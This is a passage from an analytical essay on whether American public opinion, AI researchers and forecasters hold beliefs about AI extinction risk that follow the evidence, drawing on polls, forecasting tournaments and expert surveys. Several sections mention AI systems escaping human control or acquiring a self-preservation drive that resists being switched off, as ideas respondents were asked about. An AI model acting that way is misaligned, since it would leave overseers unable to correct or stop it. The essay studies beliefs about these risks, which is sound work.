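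Results also depend on which answers the poll offers. When Pew offered a middle option, "equally concerned and excited", 37% chose it. Without that option, many of these people would have said they were more concerned or more excited.

The public's beliefs about AI risk also respond to comparisons with other dangers. In May 2023, hundreds of AI researchers and company heads signed a one-sentence statement by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, that mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) cites two surveys that used the statement word for word. In a national poll in 2023, 70% of voters agreed with it, and in a 2024 survey of Harvard undergraduates, about 40% did. The research group Rethink Priorities found that 59%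 of American adults agreed, and then asked a new sample to explain their answers.

About 31% of that sample disagreed with the sentence. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* categorizes their reasons. The figures below are percentages of those who disagreed, and one person could give several reasons.

| Reason for disagreeing | Share |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
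| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| People will stay in control of AI | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of such harm | 5% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |

The largest group objected to how the sentence ranked AI risk against other dangers. "It's not nuclear war bad," one person wrote. Many others brought up climate change, which the sentence doesn't mention. Some of these people might well support measures against AI risk, so the number who disagreed with the sentence overstates how many think AI is safe.

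The respondents' reasons also give some evidence of why people dismiss the risk. Several thought that an AI can only do what its programmers tell it to. One couldn't see why people would be unable to switch off a dangerous system, and admitted that they didn't fully understand AI. This looks more like ignorance than like loyalty or comfort. But these explanations can't rule out comfort, because few people would write that they hold a belief because it is comforting, and they may not know it themselves.

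One respondent reasoned that AI must be far from dangerous because Siri, Apple's voice assistant, couldn't reliably take down a text message. That is weak evidence about the future, but a person who relies on it should become more worried as the technology improves. So should everyone who answered "not yet" in 2023.

### Has concern risen with the evidence?

Pew Research Center has asked Americans almost every year since 2021 how they feel about the growing use of AI in daily life, changing the wording slightly after the first survey. *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* reports the results.

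| Year | More concerned than excited | Equally concerned and excited | More excited than concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Nearly all of the increase in the share of concerned Americans came between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT reached a mass audience and the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement about extinction. The share did not change over the next three years, although AI improved enormously. Kestin and Soares mention that AI became good enough to win the International Mathematical Olympiad more than a decade before forecasters had expected. On this measure, the public reacted when AI became famous but hardly responded to its later progress.

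The flat line is limited evidence because the question is about daily life, not catastrophe. It also misses any change from mildly worried to terrified, since a person would give the same answer both times. Greater capability also doesn't necessarily mean greater risk, and evidence that developers can control their systems should make people less worried. But this could explain the whole pattern only if good and bad news had cancelled out for three years in a row.

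Other repeated polls moved differently over the same period. According to Gallup (2026), attitudes to AI improved for two years and then cooled. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports that, as attitudes cooled, the share who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31% to nearly 40% in a year. In Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll, 55% said AI will do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, 11 points more than in April 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them*, 2026). If concern simply followed AI's abilities, it should have risen throughout in all three series.

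The recent increases may also have little to do with catastrophe. Over the same 11 months, the share of Americans who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% to 70%. When Quinnipiac released its September results, the computer scientist Brian O'Neill pointed out that people worried much more about humans using AI to harm each other than about AI itself threatening humanity.

A sudden event would make a sharper test. In September 2026 the heads of leading AI companies called for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up, and several polls on AI and human survival followed. The 63% and 73% in September don't show that the warnings alarmed people, because the questions were too different to compare with the one in June, when 27% thought extinction likely. The one Quinnipiac question that can be compared was only about daily life, and the share expecting more harm than good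 barely changed, from 55% in March to 53% in September, according to Anadolu Agency (2026). Distrust may also have limited the effect of the warnings, since 74% of respondents had very little or no trust in the executives of AI companies.

The evidence lacks a survey that has repeated the same question about catastrophe over many years. Our World in Data describes two trackers by the polling firm YouGov as among the few sources on how opinion about AI has changed. In one, YouGov asks workers whether they fear automation, and in the other it asks whether robots will ever be more intelligent than humans.

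### Worry about society and worry about oneself

Travis M.'s *What's scaring people about AI?* describes a study of 403 Americans that the website Clearer Thinking ran in October 2025. Participants said how concerned they were about AI's effects on society and on their own lives, then rated 16 specific concerns. Of the participants, 43% were more concerned for society than for themselves, only 2.4% were more concerned for themselves, and the rest were equally concerned for both.

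Extinction would kill respondents along with everyone else, so they seem to have had other harms in mind. Misinformation, scams and authoritarian control worried them most, and a person can reasonably expect these to harm society more than they harm her. Similarly, in Quinnipiac's March poll, 70% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, but only 30% feared that it would make their own job obsolete, according to Government Technology's *How many Americans are worried that AI will make their jobs obsolete?*. Both expectations could be accurate. People may also underestimate the danger to themselves, but the survey doesn't show whether they do.

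The difference may also come from where people get their information. They may have seen firsthand that AI has done little damage in their own lives, but they learn about its effects on society mostly from the news and from other people. If so, their own experience is less able to correct their worry about society, which is the larger of the two.

The study supports one claim by Edlin and colleagues, that people think about politics in terms of what is good for others. Participants clearly did not judge AI only by what it would do to them. But they only had to give a rating, so the study can't show how much work they would do to get the answer right.

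Clearer Thinking also tested whether a dozen characteristics, including age, income, education and politics, predicted how concerned a person was overall. Together they explained only 8% of the variation. Women and people who described themselves as spiritual were slightly more concerned. Political views and self-rated knowledge of AI made no noticeable difference. If people chose their views on AI to match a social identity, some of these traits should have predicted concern better. But the low figure doesn't show that people were following the evidence, because careless answers would also be hard to predict.

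### What one evening can change

People can also change their minds after hearing the arguments. In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a public talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He spoke for about 13 minutes. The Harvard physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him and raised counterarguments for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after.

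The 89 people who answered both surveys estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if companies kept developing it largely unimpeded. They chose from seven ranges, and the median answer rose from 40–60% in the first survey to 60–80% in the second. The midpoints of those ranges are 50% and 70%.

The median makes the change look larger than it was. It rose by 20 points because the middle person crossed from one range into the next. Most people (61%) chose the same range both times, while 33% moved up and 7% moved down. The average rose by only about 6 percentage points, from 50.5% to 56.9%.

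Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them, though ten people are too few to show a trend.

People who are learning should behave this way. In the earlier model, a newcomer who receives one unit of information should move halfway towards it, while someone who has already gathered nine units should move only an eleventh of the way. Unfortunately, people would also behave this way if a confident speaker could easily sway an audience that hasn't heard the replies.

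Before the event, people who had read a lot about AI risk gave estimates no higher than those of people who had read little, which counts against the more flattering explanation. If the arguments had a lasting effect on everyone who heard them, the well-read attendees should have arrived more worried. Perhaps the effect wears off, or people who keep reading find counterarguments that lower their estimates again. The attendees had also chosen to come, so the well-read among them may not resemble other well-read people.

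Self-selection is a serious problem for the study. Before Soares spoke, the typical attendee put the risk at about 50%, while the median AI researcher in a 2023 survey said 5%, and 93% of attendees already agreed that the risk should be a global priority. People who come to a talk with such a title may also be unusually receptive to it. Kestin and Soares acknowledge this, and add that attendees may have felt some pressure to report higher numbers after the talk, even anonymously. The study also had no comparison group, and the second survey came straight after the event, so nobody knows what the attendees thought a month later.

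About four in ten people changed their answer within about an hour, so these beliefs are not fixed, unlike those of the admirers of Stalin in the LessWrong post, which no new fact would change. But for people's beliefs to track the risk, they would also have to react differently to worse arguments. A researcher could test this by randomly assigning people to hear either Soares or an equally skilled speaker who thinks the risk is small. If each audience simply moved towards its speaker's view, the event would have measured persuasion. If both audiences moved in the same direction, or if people moved less when a speaker's arguments contained errors, that would be evidence that they were judging what they heard.

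### Is AI becoming a partisan issue?

Pew's overall figures have been flat since 2023 because opposite changes in the two parties nearly cancelled out. Anderson and Bishop (2025), in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, report that the share of Republicans who were more concerned than excited fell from 59% in 2023 to 50% in 2025, while the share of Democrats rose from 46% to 51%. By 2026, according to Roser, the figures were 49% for Republicans and 56% for Democrats. The share had been 13 points higher among Republicans in 2023, and was now 7 points higher among Democrats.

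Both parties could see the same AI systems and the same incidents, so new evidence about AI does not easily explain these opposite movements. Some people may have changed party instead of changing their minds about AI, but a change of president is a more obvious cause. The Washington Times (2026) reports that Republicans and Democrats had similar opinions of AI companies in 2024. Two years later, under an administration that promotes AI and has cut back federal oversight, Republicans liked these companies more and Democrats had a very low opinion of them. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) adds that Donald Trump has resisted calls for a slowdown because he fears that China would take the lead.

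How divided the parties look depends on the question. The table's May figures come from YouGov (2026), and a later question on how serious the risks are is from YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

| Question, 2026 | Source | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited, June | Roser, from Pew | 56% | 49% | 7 points |
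| AI is moving too fast, May | YouGov | 77% | 68% | 9 points |
| AI is developing too fast, September | Labow, from AP-NORC | 76% | 54% | 22 points |
| AI's risks are very serious, September | YouGov | 53% | 29% | 24 points |

The two questions about speed are almost the same. Between May and September the gap more than doubled, almost entirely because fewer Republicans said that AI was moving too fast. We would expect this if Republican voters were starting to follow their president. But it is only weak evidence, because different pollsters asked the questions, and YouGov, unlike AP-NORC, polls people who have signed up to take surveys.

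Even so, AI is not yet a badge of group membership in Kahan's sense. More than half of Republicans still think that AI is developing too fast, and similar shares of both parties want the government to keep it under human control. A Republican barber who worries about AI would find plenty of customers who agree with him, and so would a Democratic barber who doesn't worry. While both parties are divided internally, people have little reason to fear standing out, and that fear is central to Kahan's account. EPIC's *Americans are more concerned about the environmental impacts of AI* describes a 2025 poll about the environmental impact of several industries. Democrats were more concerned than Republicans about every industry, but the gap was smallest for AI, at 13 points.

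The reversal between the parties also fits poorly with Kahan's explanation of climate opinion, which rests on deep values such as individualism, because the parties do not swap such values in three years. Partisan opinions about the economy do reverse that quickly, as they did after Trump returned to office. If AI opinion follows the same pattern, it could reverse again under another president, and it would be better evidence of who governs than of how dangerous AI is.

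Kahan's survey suggests that we would learn more by checking whether the gap between the parties grows with knowledge than by measuring its size. Clearer Thinking's finding that knowledge doesn't predict concern can't settle this, because if knowledge made progressives more worried and conservatives less worried, the two effects would cancel out in the average. Clearer Thinking also asked people to rate their own knowledge, whereas Kahan and colleagues measured science literacy.

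The political scientist Matt Levendusky, quoted in ScienceBlog's *Most Americans think AI will make their lives worse*, thinks the public is still waiting to see what politicians will do about AI. If the parties take opposite sides, Kahan's theory predicts that the best-informed voters will be the first to know which opinion is expected of them.

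## Do experts' and forecasters' beliefs follow the risk more closely?

Most people have never studied AI, so ignorance alone could explain why their beliefs follow the risk only weakly. AI researchers and skilled forecasters know far more, and a bad mistake can damage their reputations. In the earlier model, information takes them less effort to get (*c* is lower) and errors harm them more (*s* is higher), so their beliefs should follow the true risk more closely.

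This holds only for errors that somebody will notice. A researcher who says that no AI will pass a certain exam by next summer may have to admit a mistake then, but one who puts the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 1% faces no such test. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, describe existential risk as a subject with extreme stakes and slow feedback, to which ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited.

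Waiting longer would do little to show which forecasts of extinction are accurate. Suppose the true chance of extinction is 10%, and one expert says 10% while another says 0.1%. There is a 90% chance that humanity survives and the second expert looks like the better judge. If humanity goes extinct, nobody will be left to compare the forecasts. Colleagues can reward or punish either forecast today, but based only on its reasoning or on whether they agree with it. The comparison with voters therefore predicts that experts will be fairly accurate about the next few years, while their forecasts for the end of the century will depend more on their temperament and the people around them.

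### The 2022 forecasting tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute tested experts on both kinds of question in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Some of the 169 participants were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or other dangers. The others were superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate forecasts over periods of up to about two years. Participants answered questions ranging from the price of hydrogen to the end of humanity, explained their answers and tried to change each other's minds.

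The institute could pay for accuracy on questions that would be answered early, but not on questions about 2100. It therefore also offered bonuses to participants who wrote persuasive explanations and correctly predicted what other participants would forecast. The table gives the median forecasts. A catastrophe here means that more than 10% of the people alive die within five years.

| By 2100 | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
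|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | about 3% | 0.38% |

AI experts estimated a probability of extinction from AI about eight times as high as superforecasters did. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the two groups disagreed more about AI than about any other danger, and few people changed their minds.

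Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find this hard to explain if participants were patiently weighing the evidence. They think it makes more sense if people looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely when they were less likely to face an embarrassing correction. In support, they point out that participants most convinced of AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future.

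This is close to what Caplan's theory predicts for experts. But the same pattern would appear if worried people sincerely thought the danger lay several decades away. That belief less easily explains why the people most convinced of AI risk also overestimated other participants' long-range forecasts. They did so even with money at stake on that question, perhaps because they were used to talking to people who agreed with them. They could still have been right about AI, since this error was about other people's forecasts.

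Participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of every risk. The institute is investigating whether this skill is an early sign of good judgement about the distant future. But people who assume that others think as they do will predict the group's forecasts well if their own views are typical, even if the group is wrong.

People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for biological and nuclear dangers. They may have answered partly from a general feeling that the world is dangerous or safe, instead of judging each danger separately. But the pattern could also be reasonable, since someone who thinks governments handle new threats badly should worry more about all of them.

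Some participants blamed the format for the lack of agreement. In the discussion under the announcement, one doubted that written comment threads could handle such complicated subjects. Another had spent about 90 minutes on a single forecast, often waited more than a week for a reply, and never got to know the dozen mostly anonymous people on the team. Under those conditions, people might fail to persuade each other even if nobody was attached to a view.

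The experts were also an unusual group. About 42% of them had attended a meeting of effective altruists, a group in which concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of superforecasters. One commenter noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, but only 19% of the superforecasters did, and suggested that the experts who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas. Nobody has tested this, but the 3% figure can't represent the views of AI researchers in general.

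### Checking the forecasts three years later

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares those answers with the forecasts. Four of the 38 questions were about AI. Three of these were about scores on standard tests of competition mathematics (MATH), general knowledge (MMLU) and understanding long texts (QuALITY). The fourth was about when AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual result.

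| What happened | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, but superforecasters did so by more, so a listener who had trusted the two groups equally should now trust the experts more on this subject. On the olympiad question, the experts considered the actual result 3.7 times as likely as the superforecasters did. Multiplying the ratios for all four questions gives about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour, which is much too high because the questions weren't independent. A single development, the rapid improvement of language models, explains most of the results.

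The experts were less accurate than the superforecasters about climate technology. They expected renewable hydrogen to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year. The superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. In all six cases, the experts expected technology to advance faster than the superforecasters did. This made them more accurate about AI but less accurate about climate technology, so their better AI forecasts may come partly from general optimism about technology and not only from knowledge of AI.

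Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering within their own fields were about equally accurate. Both did far better than a group of educated members of the public, whose typical score would have placed them at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament. This fits the prediction that people with skill and something to lose will do well on questions that others can check. But individual participants did no better than two simple rules, assuming no change and assuming that current trends would continue. Only the group's median forecast showed some sign of beating the no-change rule.

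AI continued to improve faster than most forecasts predicted. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most, experts had underestimated it somewhat less, and the heads of AI companies had slightly overestimated it. Todd, who makes forecasts himself, had expected AI to score 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. It reached 94% that September. So experts' beliefs about AI lagged behind its progress even where feedback came quickly.

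### Who is the better judge of the long-term risk?

Short-term accuracy did not show whose long-term forecasts to trust, though the tournament's organisers had hoped it would. The correlations between participants' accuracy and their estimates of various long-term risks were all close to zero, so the most accurate forecasters were not clearly more or less worried than the least accurate.

One reason is that the two sides often agreed about the near future. A commenter on the tournament's announcement quotes its report as finding "surprisingly high levels of agreement on 45 shorter-run indicators" between the participants most and least concerned about AI. Two forecasters might both expect an AI to reach a certain test score in 2024, even if one thinks that such systems will eventually escape human control and the other thinks that people will manage them like any other machine. Whatever the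 score is, their predictions will be equally right or wrong, so it can't help anyone decide which of them to believe about 2100.

Many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which is why the simple rules did so well. Someone who always expects the world to carry on as before would also have scored well. That habit might be dangerous in the long run, because it would lead them to give a low estimate of AI risk whatever the evidence.

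Some people could therefore be tracking the risk well even if the correlation is near zero. Suppose half of the forecasters would revise their estimates if the evidence changed and the other half never would. If the typical estimate in both halves were 1%, nobody could tell the halves apart by comparing their estimates at one moment. They would differ only once new evidence arrived. The follow-up shows only that nobody's short-term accuracy is yet a reason to give their extinction estimate extra trust.

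### Does knowledge make experts worry?

If experts' beliefs depend on what they know, those who have studied the arguments for AI risk should differ from those who haven't. Field (2025) looked for such a difference in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (P(doom) is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe). Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly researchers who had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and 111 responded. About two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers.

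The experts' answers formed two clusters of opinions that tended to go together. The first was the view of AI as a controllable tool. Experts who thought future AI systems would have no goals of their own also tended to think that people could always switch them off and that warnings of catastrophe were overstated. The second was the view of AI as an uncontrollable agent. Experts who expected advanced systems to develop a drive for self-preservation were more likely to say that researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

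Many experts did not fit neatly into either cluster. 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks, so at least a fifth agreed with both. That is reasonable for someone who thinks the danger is real but smaller than activists claim.

Field also asked how well the experts knew certain terms. One was "scalable oversight", which means methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Of the experts who knew the term well or fairly well, 15% agreed that people can always just turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Another was "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same subgoals, such as avoiding being switched off. Of the experts familiar with it, 29% thought that future AIs would be mere tools,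 compared with 41% of the rest.

Field concludes that some scepticism may come from not knowing the research rather than from disagreeing with it. But only 23% of the sample, about 26 people, knew "scalable oversight" well or fairly well, so the 15% of them who agreed is about four people. The safety researchers could also account for part of the difference, because they rejected the claim about switching off AI almost unanimously and knew the terms better than anyone else. If eight of the 26 were safety researchers and none of them agreed, 22% of the other 18 would have agreed. That is still well below 41%, but in such a small group two or three different answers would change the percentage a lot.

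The difference could also arise if concern leads people to learn. People who already fear AI have more reason to read about controlling it than people who find the idea silly. Worried researchers also invented much of the vocabulary, so knowing it is partly a sign of having spent time among them. Similarly, people who know what a rising sign is are probably more likely to believe in astrology, but that correlation isn't evidence that astrology is true.

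A sceptic could reverse Field's argument. The most concerned experts were slightly less familiar with standard machine learning, so perhaps they worry because they don't know how real systems work. Trusting the worried experts because they know safety research would, by the same reasoning, justify trusting the unworried ones because they know engineering. Neither association shows how one person's concern would change if they learned more.

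In a small experiment within Field's survey, each expert read one of four texts, chosen at random. Three warned of dangers from AI or other technology, and the fourth was a news article about AI that did not mention extinction. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the warnings did not clearly raise it more than the news article did. This counts against the idea that sceptics only need to hear the arguments once. But a few minutes' reading is a poor substitute for knowing a field, and only 87 people reached this part of the survey, about 22 for each text, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

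Experts may also disagree about things that reading cannot yet settle. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, which interviews scientists and technologists. They collected 209 conclusions about existential risk from AI and compared the optimistic ones with the pessimistic ones. The two sides disagreed about what will happen and what causes what, but rarely about present facts.

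They compare, for example, Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who considers the danger overstated, with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks that permanent control of superintelligent AI is impossible. Both regard extinction as unacceptable, and they agree about the current state of the technology. But LeCun expects gradual development in which people repair failures as they appear, while Yampolskiy thinks that one failure could be final. They could therefore still disagree even if they knew all the same facts about today's systems.

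If this is typical, experts' beliefs could follow the risk weakly just because the decisive evidence doesn't exist yet, even without any influence from comfort or loyalty. The lack of evidence would also make it easy for comfort and loyalty to influence what experts believe, because a person who can't check a forecast can choose the one they prefer. Koçak and colleagues analysed only what the guests said in public, so they can't tell how far either explanation applies.

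### What surveys of AI researchers can measure

Larger surveys than Field's give a better picture of the profession. Sandle (2026) reported the newest of these in November, in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*. More than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced systems. A researcher could hold that policy view because of cyberattacks or job losses, for example, while thinking extinction very unlikely.

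The longest series comes from the research group AI Impacts, which surveyed researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In the December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 researchers predicted when AI would solve a famous open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, and the median answer was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize Problem in September 2026, about 28 years earlier, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. The researchers had published at leading conferences in their field, and the question had a clear answer, unlike questions about extinction.

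The earlier surveys are now more useful for what they show about the questions than for their estimates. In 2023 AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 researchers and received 2,778 responses. It randomly assigned respondents one of three versions of a question about human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. One group estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause this, and a second estimated the probability that they would do so within 100 years. Both medians were 5%. The third group estimated the probability that it would happen because humans couldn't control advanced AI, and their median was 10%.

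The third outcome is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely. Different people answered each version, so no individual contradicted themselves, but random assignment should have made the groups alike. The researchers evidently didn't work out their answers from a settled view of the risk. The mention of losing control may have brought a vivid danger to mind. AI Impacts' *FAQ* emphasises that all the medians were at least 5%, which is good evidence that most researchers did not dismiss the risk. But if naming a cause can double the answer, such questions are a poor way to tell whether beliefs follow the risk from year to year.

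Changing the question's format had a far larger effect on the public. The Forecasting Research Institute gave some people examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for the probability of extinction in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were almost a million times lower than those of people who answered in percentages. If experts reacted the same way, their estimates would mean very little.

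AI Impacts gives several reasons to doubt that researchers' estimates are tiny probabilities rounded up. A researcher who thought the chance was one in a million and felt obliged to enter a whole number would presumably enter 0% or 1%, not 5%. Many respondents gave 10% or more, which rounding explains even less well. Researchers who had thought a lot about the subject, and so had more time to notice such a mistake, gave similar or slightly higher estimates. These reasons are reasonable, but nobody seems to have tried the "1 in X" format on AI researchers. A member of the Forecasting Research Institute's staff could say only that the format had probably affected the tournament's participants less than the public.

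Critics have also suspected that worried researchers are more likely to complete such surveys. To check this, AI Impacts looked only at respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of AI smarter than humans, meaning the subject had come up in conversation a few times at most. Their median answer was also 5%.

This answers the critics fairly well, but someone who can barely remember thinking about a subject can't have arrived at 5% by studying it. For those researchers, 5% may be a conventional way of saying "unlikely, but not impossible". The median probability researchers gave to "extremely bad" outcomes was also 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, although modern language models appeared during that period. Good and bad news may have cancelled out, or many researchers may have given a number that no realistic new evidence would have changed.

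### Have experts changed their minds as AI improved?

A panel that questions the same people repeatedly can show whether their beliefs move with events. The Forecasting Research Institute has run one, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), since June 2025. The institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes a panel of more than 300 experts in computer science, industry, economics and policy, along with 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public.

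The first results are evidence against the idea that professional loyalties settle what experts believe. When the institute compared the professions' forecasts of AI progress in pairs, only 32 of 408 comparisons (7.8%) showed a significant difference, not much more than the 5% expected by chance. This is despite economists' reputation for doubting AI and AI company employees' reputation for exaggerating it. The disagreement was within each profession. A quarter of all experts gave AI at least an 81% chance of helping substantially to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, while another quarter gave it 30% or less. Loyalties to a smaller circle could still matter, since people in the same profession can have very different friends.

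The wording of one LEAP question also led to a reporting error. Panelists predicted what percentage of the panel would say, in December 2030, that the world most resembled a "rapid" scenario, in which AI outperforms any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer. The average expert answered 23%, which the institute first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. It corrected the report after readers pointed out that an expert would give the same answer whether they were almost certain that 23% of the panel would choose the scenario or thought this was only the most likely of many possible results.

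In May and June 2026, the panel estimated the probability that AI would cause a catastrophe, defined as in the tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the median expert's estimates for different rates of AI progress before 2030.

| AI catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

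Without either condition, the experts gave 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). These figures are not directly comparable with the 5% in the AI Impacts surveys, because a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity doesn't have to be permanent, and AI could permanently disempower people without killing that many.

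The conditional forecasts come close to the definition of tracking, because the experts say what they would believe if the evidence were different. They also make it possible to calculate how far an expert's estimate should move. An expert who accepts the median figures for 2100 and, for simplicity, ignores scenarios between slow and rapid progress should give an overall estimate of 3.6% if she thinks rapid progress has a 20% chance. If events persuade her that the chance is 60%, her estimate should rise to 6.8%. However, it is easier to see which scenario calls for the larger number when the two are side by side than to raise one's own estimate a year later, after having been wrong.

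There is some evidence that experts do this, at least on a related question. In summer 2025 and again in April and May 2026, LEAP's panelists rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 7 is a "technology of the decade", 8 a "technology of the century" and 9 a "technology of the millennium". AI had advanced faster than most of them expected, so their ratings should have risen. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the average changes for panelists who answered both times.

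| Group | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Superforecasters had underestimated AI by more than the experts had, and they revised their forecasts about twice as much. By 2026 the two groups gave almost the same forecasts. Four months of argument in the 2022 tournament had failed to bring them together on extinction, so events may persuade people when arguments don't. The public's forecasts needed the most correction but hardly changed. We would expect this difference if skilled forecasters keep watching a subject while most other people rely on whatever information reaches them.

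Individual ratings changed more than the averages show, though. Among the experts and superforecasters, 15% raised their ratings by more than a point and 11% lowered them by that much, after seeing much the same news. The ratings also cover only AI's importance, not whether its effects will be good or bad.

On LEAP's panel, the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event killing at least 50 people or doing $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the public gave only 35%. Yet only 42% of the public expected AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive, compared with 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters. The groups that thought a serious AI disaster more likely were also more optimistic about AI as a whole. A person's general attitude to AI is therefore a poor guide to how dangerous they think it is,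 and this is as true of experts as of people who tell pollsters they are concerned.

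## How do money, career and community affect the beliefs of people close to AI?

Some people's income, reputation and friendships depend on a particular view of AI risk. They include AI company employees, investors, safety researchers and campaigners. *AI risk and the rational voter* gives the example of an AI company employee who adds 0.001% to the risk of human extinction and rounds this to zero because her career depends on doing so.

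### The AI worker's calculation

If the worker values her own life at $10 million, an extra 0.001% chance of dying costs her

$10,000,000 × 0.00001 = $100.

That is 80,000 times the ordinary citizen's selfish stake, but still trivial next to a salary. The expected number of deaths is

8,000,000,000 × 0.00001 = 80,000.

Suppose that moving to her next-best job would cost her $1 million over her career. At $10 million a life, the expected harm to other people is $800 billion. She can rationally round that harm to zero and stay only if she cares about a stranger less than 1/800,000 as much as she cares about herself. The altruistic citizen needed about that much concern for strangers to justify an hour's reading, but for the worker it would justify giving up $1 million.

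The worker could dispute the figure of 0.001%, which is only an illustration. A company with 5,000 such employees would add 5% to the risk of extinction. If she resigned, the company would probably replace her, and if her replacement did 99% as much harm, her resignation would prevent 800 expected deaths instead of 80,000. Leaving would then make sense only if she cared about a stranger at least 1/8,000 as much as about herself. She might also think her work lowers the risk because her company is more careful than its rivals.

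These replies could be correct, but they are also very convenient for a worker who wants to keep her job. Even if she doesn't believe that AI is safe, she can stay with a clear conscience if she believes that someone else would do the same work, or do it worse.

The company pays her for her work, whatever she privately thinks, so her salary does not directly reward any of these beliefs. A completely selfish worker could accept that AI might kill everyone, keep working and count the danger as a $100 expense. Likewise, the Alphabet or Nvidia shareholder in the post receives the same dividend whether or not she worries. Money can explain why people keep building or funding a dangerous technology. To explain why they would also misjudge the danger, we need a reason the truth would be unpleasant for them.

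### How denial can spread through a group

The economist Roland Bénabou (2013) offers such a reason in *Groupthink*. In his model, people working on a shared project all receive the same news about it, good or bad. Each person either accepts bad news or finds a way to ignore it, then decides whether to keep working. While they wait for the outcome, they feel hope or dread in proportion to what they expect. How much each person finally gains or loses depends on how many kept working.

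The following numbers are only an illustration. Good news arrives four times out of five. If everyone works, each person eventually gains $100 after good news and loses $100 after bad news. A fifth of that gain or loss comes from the person's own work and the rest from her colleagues'. Working takes $10 worth of effort, and each dollar she expects to gain or lose later brings her 25 cents' worth of hope or dread now.

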